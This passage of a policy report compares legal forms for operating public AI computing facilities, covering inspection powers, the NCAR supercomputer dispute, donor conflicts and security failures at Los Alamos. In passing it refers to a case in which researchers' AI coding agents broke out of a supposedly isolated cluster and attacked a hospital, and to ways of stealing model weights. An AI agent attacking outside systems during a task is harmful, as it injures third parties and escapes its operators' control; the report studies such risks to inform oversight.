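### Does anyone inspect AI facilities for AI hazards?

No American body has legal authority to inspect a public computing facility for hazards specific to AI, such as agents that can reach the internet or models that help users make weapons. A sponsor can give itself that right in an agreement, but this does not provide an inspector from outside the sponsor.

Congress has not given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, power to enter a computer centre or demand its logs. CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests companies' models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with the companies.

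Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, is larger and does similar work. It also relies on cooperation and has no statutory powers of inspection. The government gave it priority access to Britain's public clusters, so if it became their watchdog, it would be inspecting a service it needs for its own research.

The European Union's AI Office has powers over providers of general-purpose AI models rather than over computing facilities. Since August 2026 the European Commission, of which the Office is part, has been able to demand documents from these providers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A supercomputer centre that supplies computing time to other people's projects is not a provider merely because a model was trained there.

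The EU's AI Act also excludes models and systems developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a product reaches the market. The pre-market exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase was written for planned trials and is a poor fit for a research agent's accidental break-in. If the team in the hospital case had been using one of the most powerful commercial models, the model's provider would have had to report any serious incident it learned of to the AI Office. The Office might then have heard about the attack from a company that had no role in running the cluster.

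### Does the inspector matter more than the operator?

One could conclude, with good evidence, that governments should worry less about the operator's form and more about who can inspect it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Center for Atmospheric Research were all FFRDCs in 2002, but outside regulators had authority over only the last two, so outside inspection is a separate choice. At Fort Detrick, CDC inspectors stopped dangerous work that the Army, as both sponsor and operator, had allowed to continue. Even secret work can be open to outside regulation. Britain handed its two nuclear weapons research sites to contractors and moved much of their oversight to outside regulators within about two years.

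The Safety Board's recent history supports the opposite view, that inspectors can do only as much as the people they inspect allow. Contractors run Nevada, Pantex and the other sites in the dispute, but that didn't help, because the instruction to withhold records came from the sponsor. The Board could only complain. An inspector needs a right to get records directly from the operator, with a penalty for refusal. NRC has that leverage because a power company needs its licence.

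Politics can also influence a regulator with licensing powers. In a second letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC's revision of 47 regulations under an executive order would weaken its oversight.

Expertise is a harder problem for AI than it was for nuclear power. By the 1990s NRC could apply standards it had developed over two decades of licensing reactors, but there is no accepted test for whether a cluster can safely contain a capable agent. An inspector with a network engineer's skills could still check simpler things, such as whether supposedly isolated machines can reach the internet and whether the logs exist. The first check would have caught the mistake that Anthropic and its testing partner made.

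CAISI understands the models but currently cannot demand records. NSF's inspector general can demand them but has little reason to employ specialists in AI agents. The inspector general may ask other agencies for help, so the two could inspect a NAIRR facility together without a new law. They would probably arrive after an incident, since neither is required to make routine visits. Congress could require such visits, but it would need to penalize any refusal of access to avoid repeating what happened to the Safety Board.

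## How independent is each form from politics, industry and its own users?

Inspectors usually arrive after an accident. In the hospital case, only the operator could have stopped the coding agents in time, and its staff would have had to be free to cut off a research team without worrying about who might object.

Politicians might object because they favour the project or because a reported failure would embarrass the government. Companies that supply the computers or models might object to any finding that their products caused the damage. Users want computing time and would rather not be policed. An operator can be well protected from one of these groups but depend heavily on another. For example, a nonprofit that takes no company money may still have a single government customer, and a consortium that could survive a hostile minister may have a board made up of its own users.

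Elected governments pay for these facilities and are entitled to decide what research they want. The operator needs protection from political interference in a narrower set of decisions, namely whom to admit, when to suspend a user, and what to report after something goes wrong.

### The dispute over the Wyoming supercomputer

The best recent evidence on political pressure comes from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, an FFRDC run by a nonprofit consortium. Most people know NCAR for weather research, but it also provides public AI infrastructure. Its supercomputing center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, houses the Derecho supercomputer and Casper, a cluster for AI and data analysis. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records that 3,752 researchers from more than 400 institutions used the supercomputing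 center in a year.

The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit with 129 member universities, has run the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) since 1960. Sixty UCAR employees worked full-time on NCAR's supercomputing center in Wyoming, which cost nearly $30 million a year. The National Science Foundation had renewed UCAR's agreement to manage NCAR through 2028, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Submits Comments Imploring Preservation of National Center for Atmospheric Research*.

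In November 2025 the White House budget office began considering plans to break up NCAR. On 15 December President Trump called Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, "weak and pathetic" for refusing to release Tina Peters, a former county clerk serving a state prison sentence for election tampering. The next day, before anyone had told NCAR or UCAR, the budget director, Russell Vought, announced on social media that NSF would be "breaking up" NCAR.

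Colorado's two senators proposed an amendment to protect NCAR, but the spending package that Congress approved in January 2026 contained no protections for it, according to Colorado Public Radio's *As the Trump administration targets NCAR, scientists rally to defend the ‘mothership’* (2026). A day later, NSF opened a consultation. In its *Dear Colleague Letter*, it asked for ideas by 13 March and promised that the replies would inform its next steps.

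NSF decided to transfer the supercomputing center without waiting for replies to the consultation. On 4 February its acting chief of staff told a senior official to pursue a transfer to the University of Wyoming, and on 12 February a grants officer wrote to NCAR that NSF "has decided to transfer stewardship". At a March meeting, UCAR's leaders asked the official handling the transfer for the reason, and he answered, "Because NSF has said so." The consultation received about 2,500 replies, and NSF admitted in court that it had not yet duly considered them.

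The February letter also barred UCAR and NCAR from commenting publicly on the restructuring without an NSF official's prior approval. UCAR's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that the organisation's president therefore could not discuss its future at a local Chamber of Commerce meeting, and that NSF told UCAR to turn down a New York Times reporter who wanted to visit. It also alleges that NSF gave UCAR six days to account for the travel costs of every employee who had attended a scientific conference, and began leaving its president out of emails about the supercomputer. The court has not ruled on these claims, though the judge noted the restriction on public comment.

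A restriction like that would be dangerous at an AI facility. After a security failure, the operator may be the only organisation that knows what happened, and a sponsor that can forbid it to speak can hide its own part in the failure. A sponsor may reasonably ask to see a press release in advance, or to delay details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to forbid the operator to warn people in danger.

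### Why the judge blocked the transfer

UCAR sued on 16 March. NSF argued that the transfer was only a proposal, so there was no final decision for a court to review. Judge R. Brooke Jackson disagreed because NSF had announced the decision on its website and already told UCAR to prepare for the transfer. On 1 June he barred NSF from taking away any of UCAR's or NCAR's rights, resources or responsibilities related to the supercomputing center while the case continued.

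Judge Jackson relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets federal courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency must examine the relevant facts and explain its choice. He found that NSF had probably broken the Act by giving no explanation and by ignoring its own consultation. NSF had never complained about how UCAR ran the center.

Internal government documents suggested some motives, including dislike of UCAR's diversity programmes and of its research's support for climate policy. The judge refused to uphold the transfer on those grounds because NSF had not given them at the time. Those reasons would also have made little sense, since NSF planned to leave the research with UCAR and move only the running of the machines. He thought the evidence strengthened the inference that the transfer was at least partly retaliation against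 Colorado.

The protection UCAR won came from administrative law, not from its FFRDC status or its 129 members. UCAR had complained that NSF bypassed the federal rules for changing an FFRDC, but the judge did not base his decision on those rules. A small nonprofit with the same agreement and no universities behind it could have made the winning argument if it could afford the lawyers.

The protection is also limited. The order stands only until the case is decided (Zhang, 2026, *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*). NSF might also start again, read the replies, write down a plausible reason, and reach the same result. The Act makes it harder for a sponsor to remove an operator out of spite, but gives the operator no right to keep the job. UCAR holds legal title to the building, but its agreements let NSF order it to transfer the title to someone else.

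An office inside NSF would have been in an even weaker position. Judge Jackson's order describes NSF as an independent agency, yet NSF carried out a plan that came from the White House budget office. If NCAR had been a division of NSF, its director could have resigned in protest but could not have sued the agency to keep the supercomputer. Outsiders can sometimes sue instead. In August 2026 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, challenged the closure of NCAR in a separate case, arguing that the administration lacked the authority to shut it (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*).

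### What the dispute cost

Between December and April, UCAR lost eight employees who worked directly with the Wyoming machines, and at least half cited the uncertainty. Another 16 left other parts of UCAR from the end of January, and nine resigned from its community programmes. UCAR estimated that hiring and training each replacement would take six months to three years. Three critical posts on the team that advises users were empty.

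These numbers are small, but the workforce was small too. At an AI cluster, the system administrators and the people who advise users are most likely to notice an agent behaving oddly. Staff with the best prospects elsewhere tend to leave first, so a political threat can weaken safety well before anyone changes a safety rule.

The injunction didn't reverse the damage. That week, Waldman (2026) reported in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center* that staff were still leaving, equipment had been offered for sale and several important projects had paused. The order also protects only the supercomputing center, not the rest of NCAR.

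In September UCAR expanded its lawsuit and asked the court to make the order permanent. *New evidence shows Boulder climate lab was dismantled* (Booth, 2026) reports that the new filing cites a White House email of 15 December. According to UCAR, a presidential aide told officials at several agencies to come to an urgent call ready to discuss "immediate actions" they could take with respect to Colorado. UCAR also accused the government of illegally delaying its records requests. The government had until 9 September to reply. By then Governor Polis had halved Peters's sentence and ordered her release, which removed the supposed cause of the dispute, but the lawsuit continued.

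### Could a contractor have sued in the same court?

UCAR probably could not have sued for the same remedy if it had worked under a procurement contract, as the operators of the Energy Department's laboratories do. The government can normally end such a contract for its own convenience. Under the Contract Disputes Act, the contractor takes its claim first to the agency's contracting officer, and then to either a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington. These bodies can award the contractor its costs and a profit on the work it has done, but they don't normally order an agency to keep a contractor. To prove that a termination for convenience was improper, a contractor generally has to show bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion, and judges start by presuming that officials act in good faith.

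A contractor can still bring some constitutional claims in an ordinary federal court, for example that the government punished it for its speech. The government usually argues that the case is really a contract dispute.

Recipients of federal awards now face a similar problem. In April 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Department of Education v. California*, let the government stop paying teacher-training grants because the dispute probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. In August it took a similar view of about $783 million in medical research grants. UCAR's case may differ because it was asking to keep its responsibilities, not to collect overdue payments. Eos reported that NSF's lawyer said at the hearing that UCAR was "in the wrong court at the wrong time", but her argument was that NSF had made no final decision. Judge Jackson's order does not discuss the Court of Federal Claims,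 and the government could raise the issue on appeal.

| Operator's position | Where it would usually take its case | What it could win |
|---|---|---|
| Office inside an agency | Nowhere, as an office; staff can appeal their own dismissals | Individual jobs back |
| Contractor whose contract the agency ends | Contracting officer, then a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims | Usually money |
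| Recipient of a cooperative agreement that disputes the legality of a decision | Federal district court, if the judge accepts that it isn't a contract claim | An order blocking the decision |
| Bidder that lost an unfair competition for a contract | GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | A new evaluation or competition, or an order halting the award |

Contracts came out ahead in an earlier comparison because they give the sponsor firmer control over a defined service. As the NCAR dispute shows, that control also lets a sponsor dismiss an operator for reporting something embarrassing as easily as for being careless.

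The difference may soon shrink. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revise the rules for federal awards so that agencies could end discretionary awards for convenience. The order also requires political appointees to review new awards. If UCAR's agreement had allowed termination for convenience, the government would have had a much stronger defense in the lawsuit, though UCAR could still have argued that convenience doesn't include retaliation.

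### Natcast and the vulnerability catalogue

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department signed a long-term funding agreement with Natcast, the nonprofit created to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center. In August 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the department was taking back about $7.4 billion, on the ground that Natcast's creation had broken the law on government corporations. He also called Natcast a "semiconductor slush fund". The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology took over responsibility for the center, and Natcast laid off most of its staff.

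It is hard to tell how much of this was political and how much was legal. Lutnick's language was plainly partisan, but GAO had objected to a similar arrangement under a Democratic president in 1998, so the legal objection was not new. Either way, Natcast's weak legal foundation left it exposed to the next administration. UCAR did not have this weakness, because universities founded it. The contrast also shows that a duty to give reasons does little to protect an operator when the sponsor has a respectable reason to give.

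Federal funding can run out even when no one is hostile to the work it supports. MITRE, a nonprofit that operates several FFRDCs, has run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list since 1999. The list gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so a hospital and its software supplier can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. On 15 April 2025 a MITRE vice-president warned the programme's board that federal funding would expire the next day. The sponsor, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), then used an option in the contract to extend it for 11 months, and the list stayed online.

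The most likely explanation is a budget decision made far too late, and there is no good evidence that anyone meant to punish MITRE. But security teams around the world depended on a service that would stop if one agency failed to act. Within a day, several members of the programme's board announced a separate foundation to run the list, citing the risk of relying on a single government sponsor.

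British universities are also exposed to political decisions. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that it said its predecessor had promised but not funded. They included an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which had already spent about £31 million on a building for it. The government revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. Few people would call the original decision anything but ordinary politics, but a university that has already put up a building for a machine has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with ministers.

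Having several funders protects a center's independence better than any of the four forms does alone. At EuroHPC's sites, a national government and the European body share the cost, so neither can easily shut down the machine by itself. Stanford's suggestion that several agencies co-sponsor an American center would have had a similar effect. However, having several funders also slows decisions on safety rules.

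### Approving every transaction

A sponsor can control an operator without dismissing it. Congress created the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, which visited all 17 of the Energy Department's laboratories. Its final report, *Securing America's Future* (2015), concluded that trust between the Department and many of the laboratories had broken down and that the Department was managing them transaction by transaction. Officials approved individual decisions that the FFRDC model leaves to the operator.

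The Commission wanted the Department to go back to setting goals and leaving the methods to the laboratories. Each laboratory would agree on an annual operating plan with the Department, which would give it room to carry out the plan and hold it accountable for the results. The Commission counted more than 50 reviews of the laboratories over four decades, many of which contained much the same complaint.

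Requiring a sponsor's detailed approval can blur responsibility. If an official has signed off on every purchase and procedure, the operator can say after an accident that it only did what the sponsor approved. Rockwell made a version of that argument at Rocky Flats. Officials may also lack the expertise to judge what they are signing. An engineer who needs to isolate a misbehaving AI agent should not have to wait for a programme officer's approval.

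Brookhaven is a counterexample, because its operator had plenty of freedom over its monitoring wells and used it badly. But the Department of Energy was probably watching the wrong things, and requiring more approvals for travel and purchasing would not have found the tritium leak. A sponsor could leave spending decisions to the operator and still run unannounced tests of whether machines meant to be isolated really are.

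A sponsor can also use its control over small transactions to pressure an operator. UCAR's allegation about conference travel costs, if true, is an example. A sponsor that already demands hundreds of approvals can punish an operator without any new power, by answering requests more slowly.

### Companies that donate, supply and bid

The NAIRR pilot depended on gifts. At the launch, Nvidia offered about $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million of cloud credits. OpenAI promised up to $1 million of credits for research on the safety, evaluation and social effects of AI. This was an unusually clear case of a company paying for independent scrutiny of its field, but OpenAI also chose the topic and supplied the product that researchers would examine.

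A donor might influence research without asking for a favourable result. It can decide which models to offer, which limits what researchers can study. Its terms of service may forbid experiments that would expose a weakness. It can also let the gift lapse. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warned that companies' terms and their enforcement discouraged good-faith safety research, since researchers who tried to make a model misbehave could lose their accounts or face legal action. They asked companies to promise such researchers protection, and suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for them. The operator of a public facility would be well placed to do this if it did not depend on the same companies.

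The best measurements of such influence come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed studies that compared drug and device research funded by manufacturers with research funded by others. The manufacturers' studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often. They were no worse on standard measures of bias, which suggests that the influence lay in choices such as what to compare the product with and what to publish. A donor of computing time has less control than a sponsor of a drug trial, so the effect at a public AI facility is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

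Conflict-of-interest rules were written mainly for people who spend public money, and they fit donors badly. A federal official who knowingly takes part in a matter affecting their own finances may be committing a crime. An FFRDC must stay free of organisational conflicts. The recipient of a cooperative agreement must tell the agency about potential conflicts and have written standards for staff who award contracts. But a company that donates computing time receives no award, so it owes few of these duties. The statute that created NSF lets it accept donated money only if the donor attaches no restriction beyond NSF's general purposes, but cloud credits aren't money, and a company can offer them for the projects it likes.

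Agencies have the strictest conflict-of-interest rules for their staff. Universities are more exposed to industry, because many allow professors to consult for companies, and a professor who helps run a cluster may have a grant from one of its suppliers, a former student who works there or a part-time job there. A purpose-built nonprofit starts with no such ties, but it will acquire them if it has to raise money. CISA made this point about the vulnerability list in September 2025, when it argued against privatising the programme. Software companies have reason to play down flaws in their own products, so a list that depended on their money might be less candid. Private funding that protects an operator from an unreliable government can therefore make it dependent on its funders instead.

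In *Democratize AI?* (2021), the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research groups, argued that a national AI research resource would strengthen the large technology companies it was supposed to counterbalance. If the government rents computing from the biggest cloud providers, public money goes to them, students learn their tools, and researchers come to think that good AI research requires enormous computers.

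Supporters can answer that researchers without a public facility still depend on those companies, because they ask them for credits directly, take jobs with them or give up the work. A public programme at least puts a selection panel between the donor and the researcher. The Task Force also proposed a mix of university, government and commercial machines, so that no single supplier would control the whole resource.

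The reply is persuasive about access but less so about dependence. Even a publicly owned machine can rely on one supplier, as Britain's Isambard-AI does with its 5,448 Nvidia chips. Ownership still matters, because Nvidia cannot withdraw chips that Bristol already has, whereas a cloud company can end a donation or change its terms. A sponsor that wants independent safety research should therefore own the computers used to test companies' models, or buy access to them on fixed terms. Donated computing is less of a problem when the donor has no particular stake in the work, as with protein simulations.

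Partnerships in which a company pays for the hardware, like AMD's at Oak Ridge, are harder to judge. If a laboratory engineer shuts the machine down after an incident, the company loses time it has paid for. The partnership agreement should specify that a safety shutdown is not a breach.

Companies can also try to become the operator. According to Eos, when NSF invited ideas for NCAR's future, the prospective managers included Lynker, a company that works for the US weather agency. UCAR cites a whistleblower's claim that the White House budget office had arranged to privatise some of NCAR's space-weather work. A member of Congress asked NSF's inspector general to investigate. The claim is unproven, but it shows why industry and political pressure can be hard to tell apart.

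### Universities that oversee themselves

A consortium is well protected from politicians because its existence doesn't depend on them. It is less independent of its users because its members are usually its customers, as at New York's Empire AI. Suppose the team in the hospital case came from a member university. The operator's chief executive would have to suspend a project at a university that helps to choose the board, and the other members would know that their own researchers might be next. This can produce leniency without corruption, because each member benefits from loose rules and bears only part of the consequences when another member's team causes harm.

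A large consortium is less beholden to any one user than a small one. UCAR has 129 members, so no single university can do much to protect its own professors, and most of the 400 or more institutions that use the Wyoming center are not members. But size may also mean that no member watches the operator closely, since many owners with small stakes tend to leave supervision to the management.

The members' interests can also diverge from the corporation's. NSF intended the Wyoming center to go to the University of Wyoming, a UCAR member, and the university filed a brief asking Judge Jackson to deny UCAR's request. The University of Oklahoma, another member, was among the prospective managers of NCAR. In March 2026, CU Boulder proposed a new university-led consortium that it would initially lead with Oklahoma and Wyoming (CU Boulder 2026). Each university may have believed it was saving part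 of a threatened institution. Even so, a sponsor that wants to remove a consortium may find willing successors among its members, so the members protect it less than their number suggests.

Universities have long judged their own researchers through the boards that review studies on human subjects. In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department reported that these boards were reviewing too much, too quickly and with too little expertise, and faced conflicts that threatened their independence. Universities depend on research income, and board members may be reluctant to block a colleague's grant.

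Moving the review outside the university doesn't necessarily help. In 2009 GAO investigators made up a surgical gel and a company to make it, and sent a proposal for human trials to three commercial review boards. Two rejected it, but the third approved it. Commercial boards charge for their reviews, so they have a financial reason to please applicants, which may matter as much as whether the reviewer works at the same university.

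A consortium can reduce the conflict by giving the power to suspend a project immediately to a safety officer whose salary does not depend on the members' votes. The project team could appeal to a panel that excludes its own university, and the sponsor would receive a copy of every decision. This arrangement is stronger than the British system, in which applicants review one another, because competitors can be too harsh or too lenient for reasons that have little to do with whether the agents are safe.

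The other forms have this problem too. At a national laboratory, the operator's own scientists are often among the heaviest users of its computers, and their results affect how the sponsor rates the operator. An agency that runs a cluster for its own programmes has a similar interest, as the Army did at Fort Detrick. A nonprofit with no university members is the most detached from its users, but it will still be reluctant to turn them away if the sponsor measures its success by how many researchers it serves.

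## How well can each form protect computers, data and models?

Even an operator that is free to suspend a well-connected professor must be able to detect when the professor's AI agents are attacking a hospital. It must also prevent theft of the data and models on its cluster. The operator's legal form largely determines which security rules it must follow, but whether those rules work depends more on its staff, budget and network design.

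### What needs protecting, and from whom

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model anywhere, without its developer's filters or any monitoring. Many researchers on public clusters use models whose weights anyone may download, so those weights don't need protection from theft. The weights that do are those of unreleased models that a company lends for testing, and of models that gained dangerous capabilities when a user adapted them.

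Confidential data, such as health records, must be kept secure to protect the people they describe. Hazardous results are harder to guard. A method for breaking into widely used software may fill only a few pages, and some research know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Criminals can also steal computing time to mine cryptocurrency. Finally, the operator has to protect outside systems, like the hospital's, from whatever its users run.

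Researchers from RAND, an American research organisation, and the security company Irregular identified 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. They graded attackers from opportunistic criminals up to the best-funded government operations. No single defence works against every attack. A firewall may keep out a criminal but not an employee who copies the weights to a thumb drive. An AI agent on a cluster resembles the employee because it already has permission to be there.

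### Which rules bind which operator

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, US agencies must rate each of their computer systems by how much harm a breach would do, and apply matching controls from a catalogue kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A senior official must accept the remaining risk before a system goes into use. The Act also covers systems that a contractor or other organisation runs on an agency's behalf, so it applies to the national laboratories, which must also follow the Energy Department's own orders.

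The NIST catalogue already contains the two controls that were missing in the hospital case. Systems rated moderate or high must block network traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it, and every system must alert its staff when logging fails. But an agency could rate a cluster for open research as low, which would exempt it from the blocking rule.

A university that runs a cluster under a cooperative agreement usually falls outside the Act because it is doing its own publicly supported work, not running the agency's system. Under the government-wide rules for federal awards, it need only take "reasonable cybersecurity and other measures" to protect information. Federal research-security policy also requires universities that receive over $50 million a year in federal research money to have programmes on cybersecurity, foreign travel, training and export controls. Much of this policy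 is about foreign governments' influence on researchers, for example through undisclosed jobs abroad, and would not have stopped a student from opening an internet connection.

Other rules depend on the type of information, regardless of who holds it. The law requires protection for some unclassified information, such as export-controlled designs. Defense Department contracts require outside organisations that hold this information to meet 110 NIST security requirements, and in November 2025 the department began phasing in checks on whether they do. Classified work requires a personal clearance for everyone with access and a facility clearance, for which officials examine the organisation's ownership, managers and premises.

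Cloud services that hold federal data need authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP. When a company gives a university researcher cloud credits through NAIRR, the researcher's work does not normally count as federal data, so FedRAMP does not usually apply.

| Operator | Security rules that normally apply | Rules that apply in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Federal information security law; FedRAMP for cloud services | Clearances, for classified work |
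| Contractor at a national laboratory | The same law, through its contract and Energy Department orders | Clearances, and fines for mishandling classified information |
| Nonprofit or university under another contract | The contract's own security clauses | Federal information security law, if it runs a system for the agency; the 110 requirements, if it holds controlled defence information |
| Nonprofit or university under a cooperative agreement | "Reasonable" measures; a research-security programme at the largest universities | Whatever else the sponsor writes into the agreement |

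The bottom row describes NAIRR's operator, and the sponsor can fill the gap by writing the NIST controls into the agreement. The top two rows look much safer on paper, but Los Alamos shows that they may not be much safer in practice.

### Warhead secrets and missing disks at Los Alamos

In the late 1990s American investigators suspected that China had obtained design secrets for US nuclear warheads from Los Alamos. In 1999 the laboratory dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee, who had copied classified files onto unmarked disks and taken them out of authorised work areas. Prosecutors never charged him with giving secrets to China. In 2000, after nine months in jail, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him for the government's treatment of him. The case showed that a scientist could remove weapons files from the laboratory's secure areas, but it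 did not prove that anyone had spied.

The political reaction went beyond what had been proved. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote that the Energy Department had embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst". The Arms Control Association reported that the board's main recommendation was to give nuclear weapons work to a new, semi-autonomous organisation, since earlier reforms had failed. Congress passed the law creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in 1999, and the agency began work in 2000 as a new layer of management over the same laboratories and contractors.

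According to Government Executive's *The Science of Secrets* (1999), the laboratories had security lapses while federal officials at headquarters ignored more than a decade of warnings.

The losses continued after NNSA took over. Two hard drives with weapon design information went missing for a time in 2000, and in 2003 the laboratory could not find nine disks and other storage items, which it had probably destroyed without keeping a record. In July 2004 the director shut the laboratory down, partly because two classified disks were missing. Teams found more than 3,400 safety and security problems during the shutdown, some work stopped for up to ten months, and the cost may have reached $370 million. Investigators later concluded that the two disks had never existed and that the laboratory had made barcodes for them by mistake, which suggests that its inventory of real disks was also unreliable.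 GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports 57 incidents between October 2002 and June 2007 in which classified information was at risk, 37 of them in the most serious category.

The best-documented breach came to light in October 2006, when police on a drug raid found a thumb drive of classified files and hundreds of pages of classified documents in the home of a woman who had worked for one of the laboratory's subcontractors. Her job had been to scan classified papers into an electronic archive. According to Fox News (2015), she later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and said she had taken the material home to catch up on her scanning.

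In *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Gregory Friedman, the Energy Department's inspector general, explained how the worker was able to take classified material. After the 1999 scandal, the Energy Secretary had ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified data onto unclassified devices, but nobody had disabled the ports on the classified computers in the room where she worked. The laboratory had also given her access to a printer she did not need, and her colleagues told investigators that the room was too noisy for them to hear it running. Her employer had brought in three scanners without federal approval. Friedman thought her deliberate violations were the root cause, but he also found that the laboratory and federal officials had monitored security badly, despite spending tens of millions of dollars on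 upgrades.

The laboratory had guards, clearances, vaults, a separate classified network and an order from a cabinet secretary, but nobody checked that the ports were closed.

### The penalty on the University of California

The University of California ran the laboratory alone through May 2006, and a new company that included the university took over on 1 June. The scanning project ran from September 2005 to August 2006, spanning the change. NNSA fined the university $3 million in its *Final Notice of Violation* (2007), the largest security or safety penalty the Energy Department had imposed since it began issuing fines in 1996. The new company faced a proposed fine of $300,000 and an order to correct its security, with further fines if it did not.

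The university had argued that the worker was a subcontractor's employee. NNSA replied that the university could not escape liability just because someone had exploited its weak controls "shortly after the university's tenure ended", according to the UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper. The university then settled, paying $2.8 million, accepting responsibility and dropping its court challenge (NNSA, 2007). The Daily Nexus reported that the money came from the university's laboratory contract revenue, not from teaching funds.

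NNSA could collect the fine because the rules for security fines were stricter than those for nuclear safety fines. Until 2005, Congress exempted the university and six other operators from safety fines. Security fines applied to those operators under any contract they signed or extended after 5 October 1999, but an operator's fines for a year could not exceed its fees for that year, according to the Department of Energy (2005).

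The Energy Department's power to issue fines would be little help if someone stole a model from one of its computers. Its *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2005) allow fines only for violations involving classified information, and the weights of most models are unclassified. The underlying nuclear statute, *42 USC 2282b*, is broader and allows fines of up to $100,000 for each violation of the Department's rules on "classified or sensitive information". The Department might therefore be able to extend its rules to some model weights without a new law, if it could fit them within the statute.

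### Did a new operator make Los Alamos safer?

The Energy Department opened the contract to competition in 2003 because it thought the university had not dealt with deep management problems. The winner was a partnership of the university, Bechtel and two other companies, and most of the staff stayed.

The new operator could point to some large improvements. Laboratory officials told GAO that since June 2006 they had cut the number of classified disks and similar items they had to track from 87,000 to 4,472 and destroyed 1.4 million old classified documents. Holding less classified material reduces the risk of losing some. The laboratory also closed about a fifth of its vault-type rooms and built a "super" vault where security professionals, not scientists, handled the material. Reported incidents fell between the 2006 fiscal year and June 2007.

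GAO thought the period was too short to show a trend. A second GAO report with the same title, *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (June 2008), also dates the effort to reduce classified holdings to 2003, so the university had begun part of the work that its successor took credit for. The laboratory still kept classified weapon parts in unapproved storage, a problem that inspectors had been raising for five years. It had closed 77 buildings in a year to shrink the site, but only two of them held anything classified, and one replacement building had 11 vault-type rooms, up from six in the old one.

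The contract gave the new operator a weak financial incentive to improve security. Of the $51.3 million it could earn for its performance in 2008, $1.43 million depended on specific security targets, and $30,000 of that was for long-term improvement. In the 2007 fiscal year it had earned $2.4 million of the $2.7 million available for such targets, even though the thumb drive had turned up in October 2006, the first month of that year. NNSA compensated for this by paying only 35% of a separate fee of about $10 million for leadership and overall performance, mainly because of the breach. The operator therefore lost about $6.5 million, more than 20 times its proposed fine.

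Computer security was slower to improve than the handling of disks. In September 2008, GAO told Congress that the better physical security was "unproven", because the laboratory had apparently failed to sustain earlier improvements, and that NNSA's local office might lack the trained staff to supervise it. Another GAO report that month called for better protection of the laboratory's unclassified network. A year later, GAO found fault with the classified network. Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009) reports that GAO wanted the laboratory to mark and list the files on that network, scan all the connected systems for weaknesses, and centralise security management so that somebody could enforce the policies.

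Changing the operator probably improved physical security much more than network security. Universities were also not the only operators with security failures. The Department of Energy's *Security Enforcement Documents* include cases at Idaho, Sandia, Oak Ridge and the Y-12 weapons plant, which other contractors ran. The documents don't show how often each kind of operator failed, so they can't show which kind is best. The laboratory's own analysis is more useful. It attributed 76% of past findings on information and computer security to inadequate policies, procedures or management controls, which a new operator inherits unless it rewrites them.

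### Open computing and closed enclaves

University computing is almost the opposite of computing at a weapons laboratory. Users log in from home or from another country, install their own software, and share data with colleagues they may never have met. A 1985 presidential directive supports this openness. It says basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and should be controlled through classification when national security requires it.

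In May 2020, attackers used stolen login details to get into several European academic supercomputers. The University of Edinburgh had to take Britain's national research supercomputer, ARCHER, out of service and make its users change their passwords and access keys. The attackers got in with keys stolen from researchers at other institutions, so they didn't have to break ARCHER's own defences.

Security that is too tight also harms research. In October 2000 the Energy Secretary set up a commission on how laboratories could protect secrets without ruining their science. Witkowsky wrote in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that the turmoil after the Los Alamos scandals had put the vitality of the laboratories at risk. An AI facility that shuts out foreign users also loses many of the best AI researchers, including some who study safety.

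One site can run both classified and unclassified computing. Los Alamos had five computer networks in 2008, only one of which carried classified information. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory now has two supercomputers of the same design. El Capitan runs nuclear weapons simulations on a classified network, and the smaller Tuolumne serves unclassified research. Staff need to learn only one kind of machine, and an outside user's mistake on Tuolumne would not ordinarily affect the weapons work.

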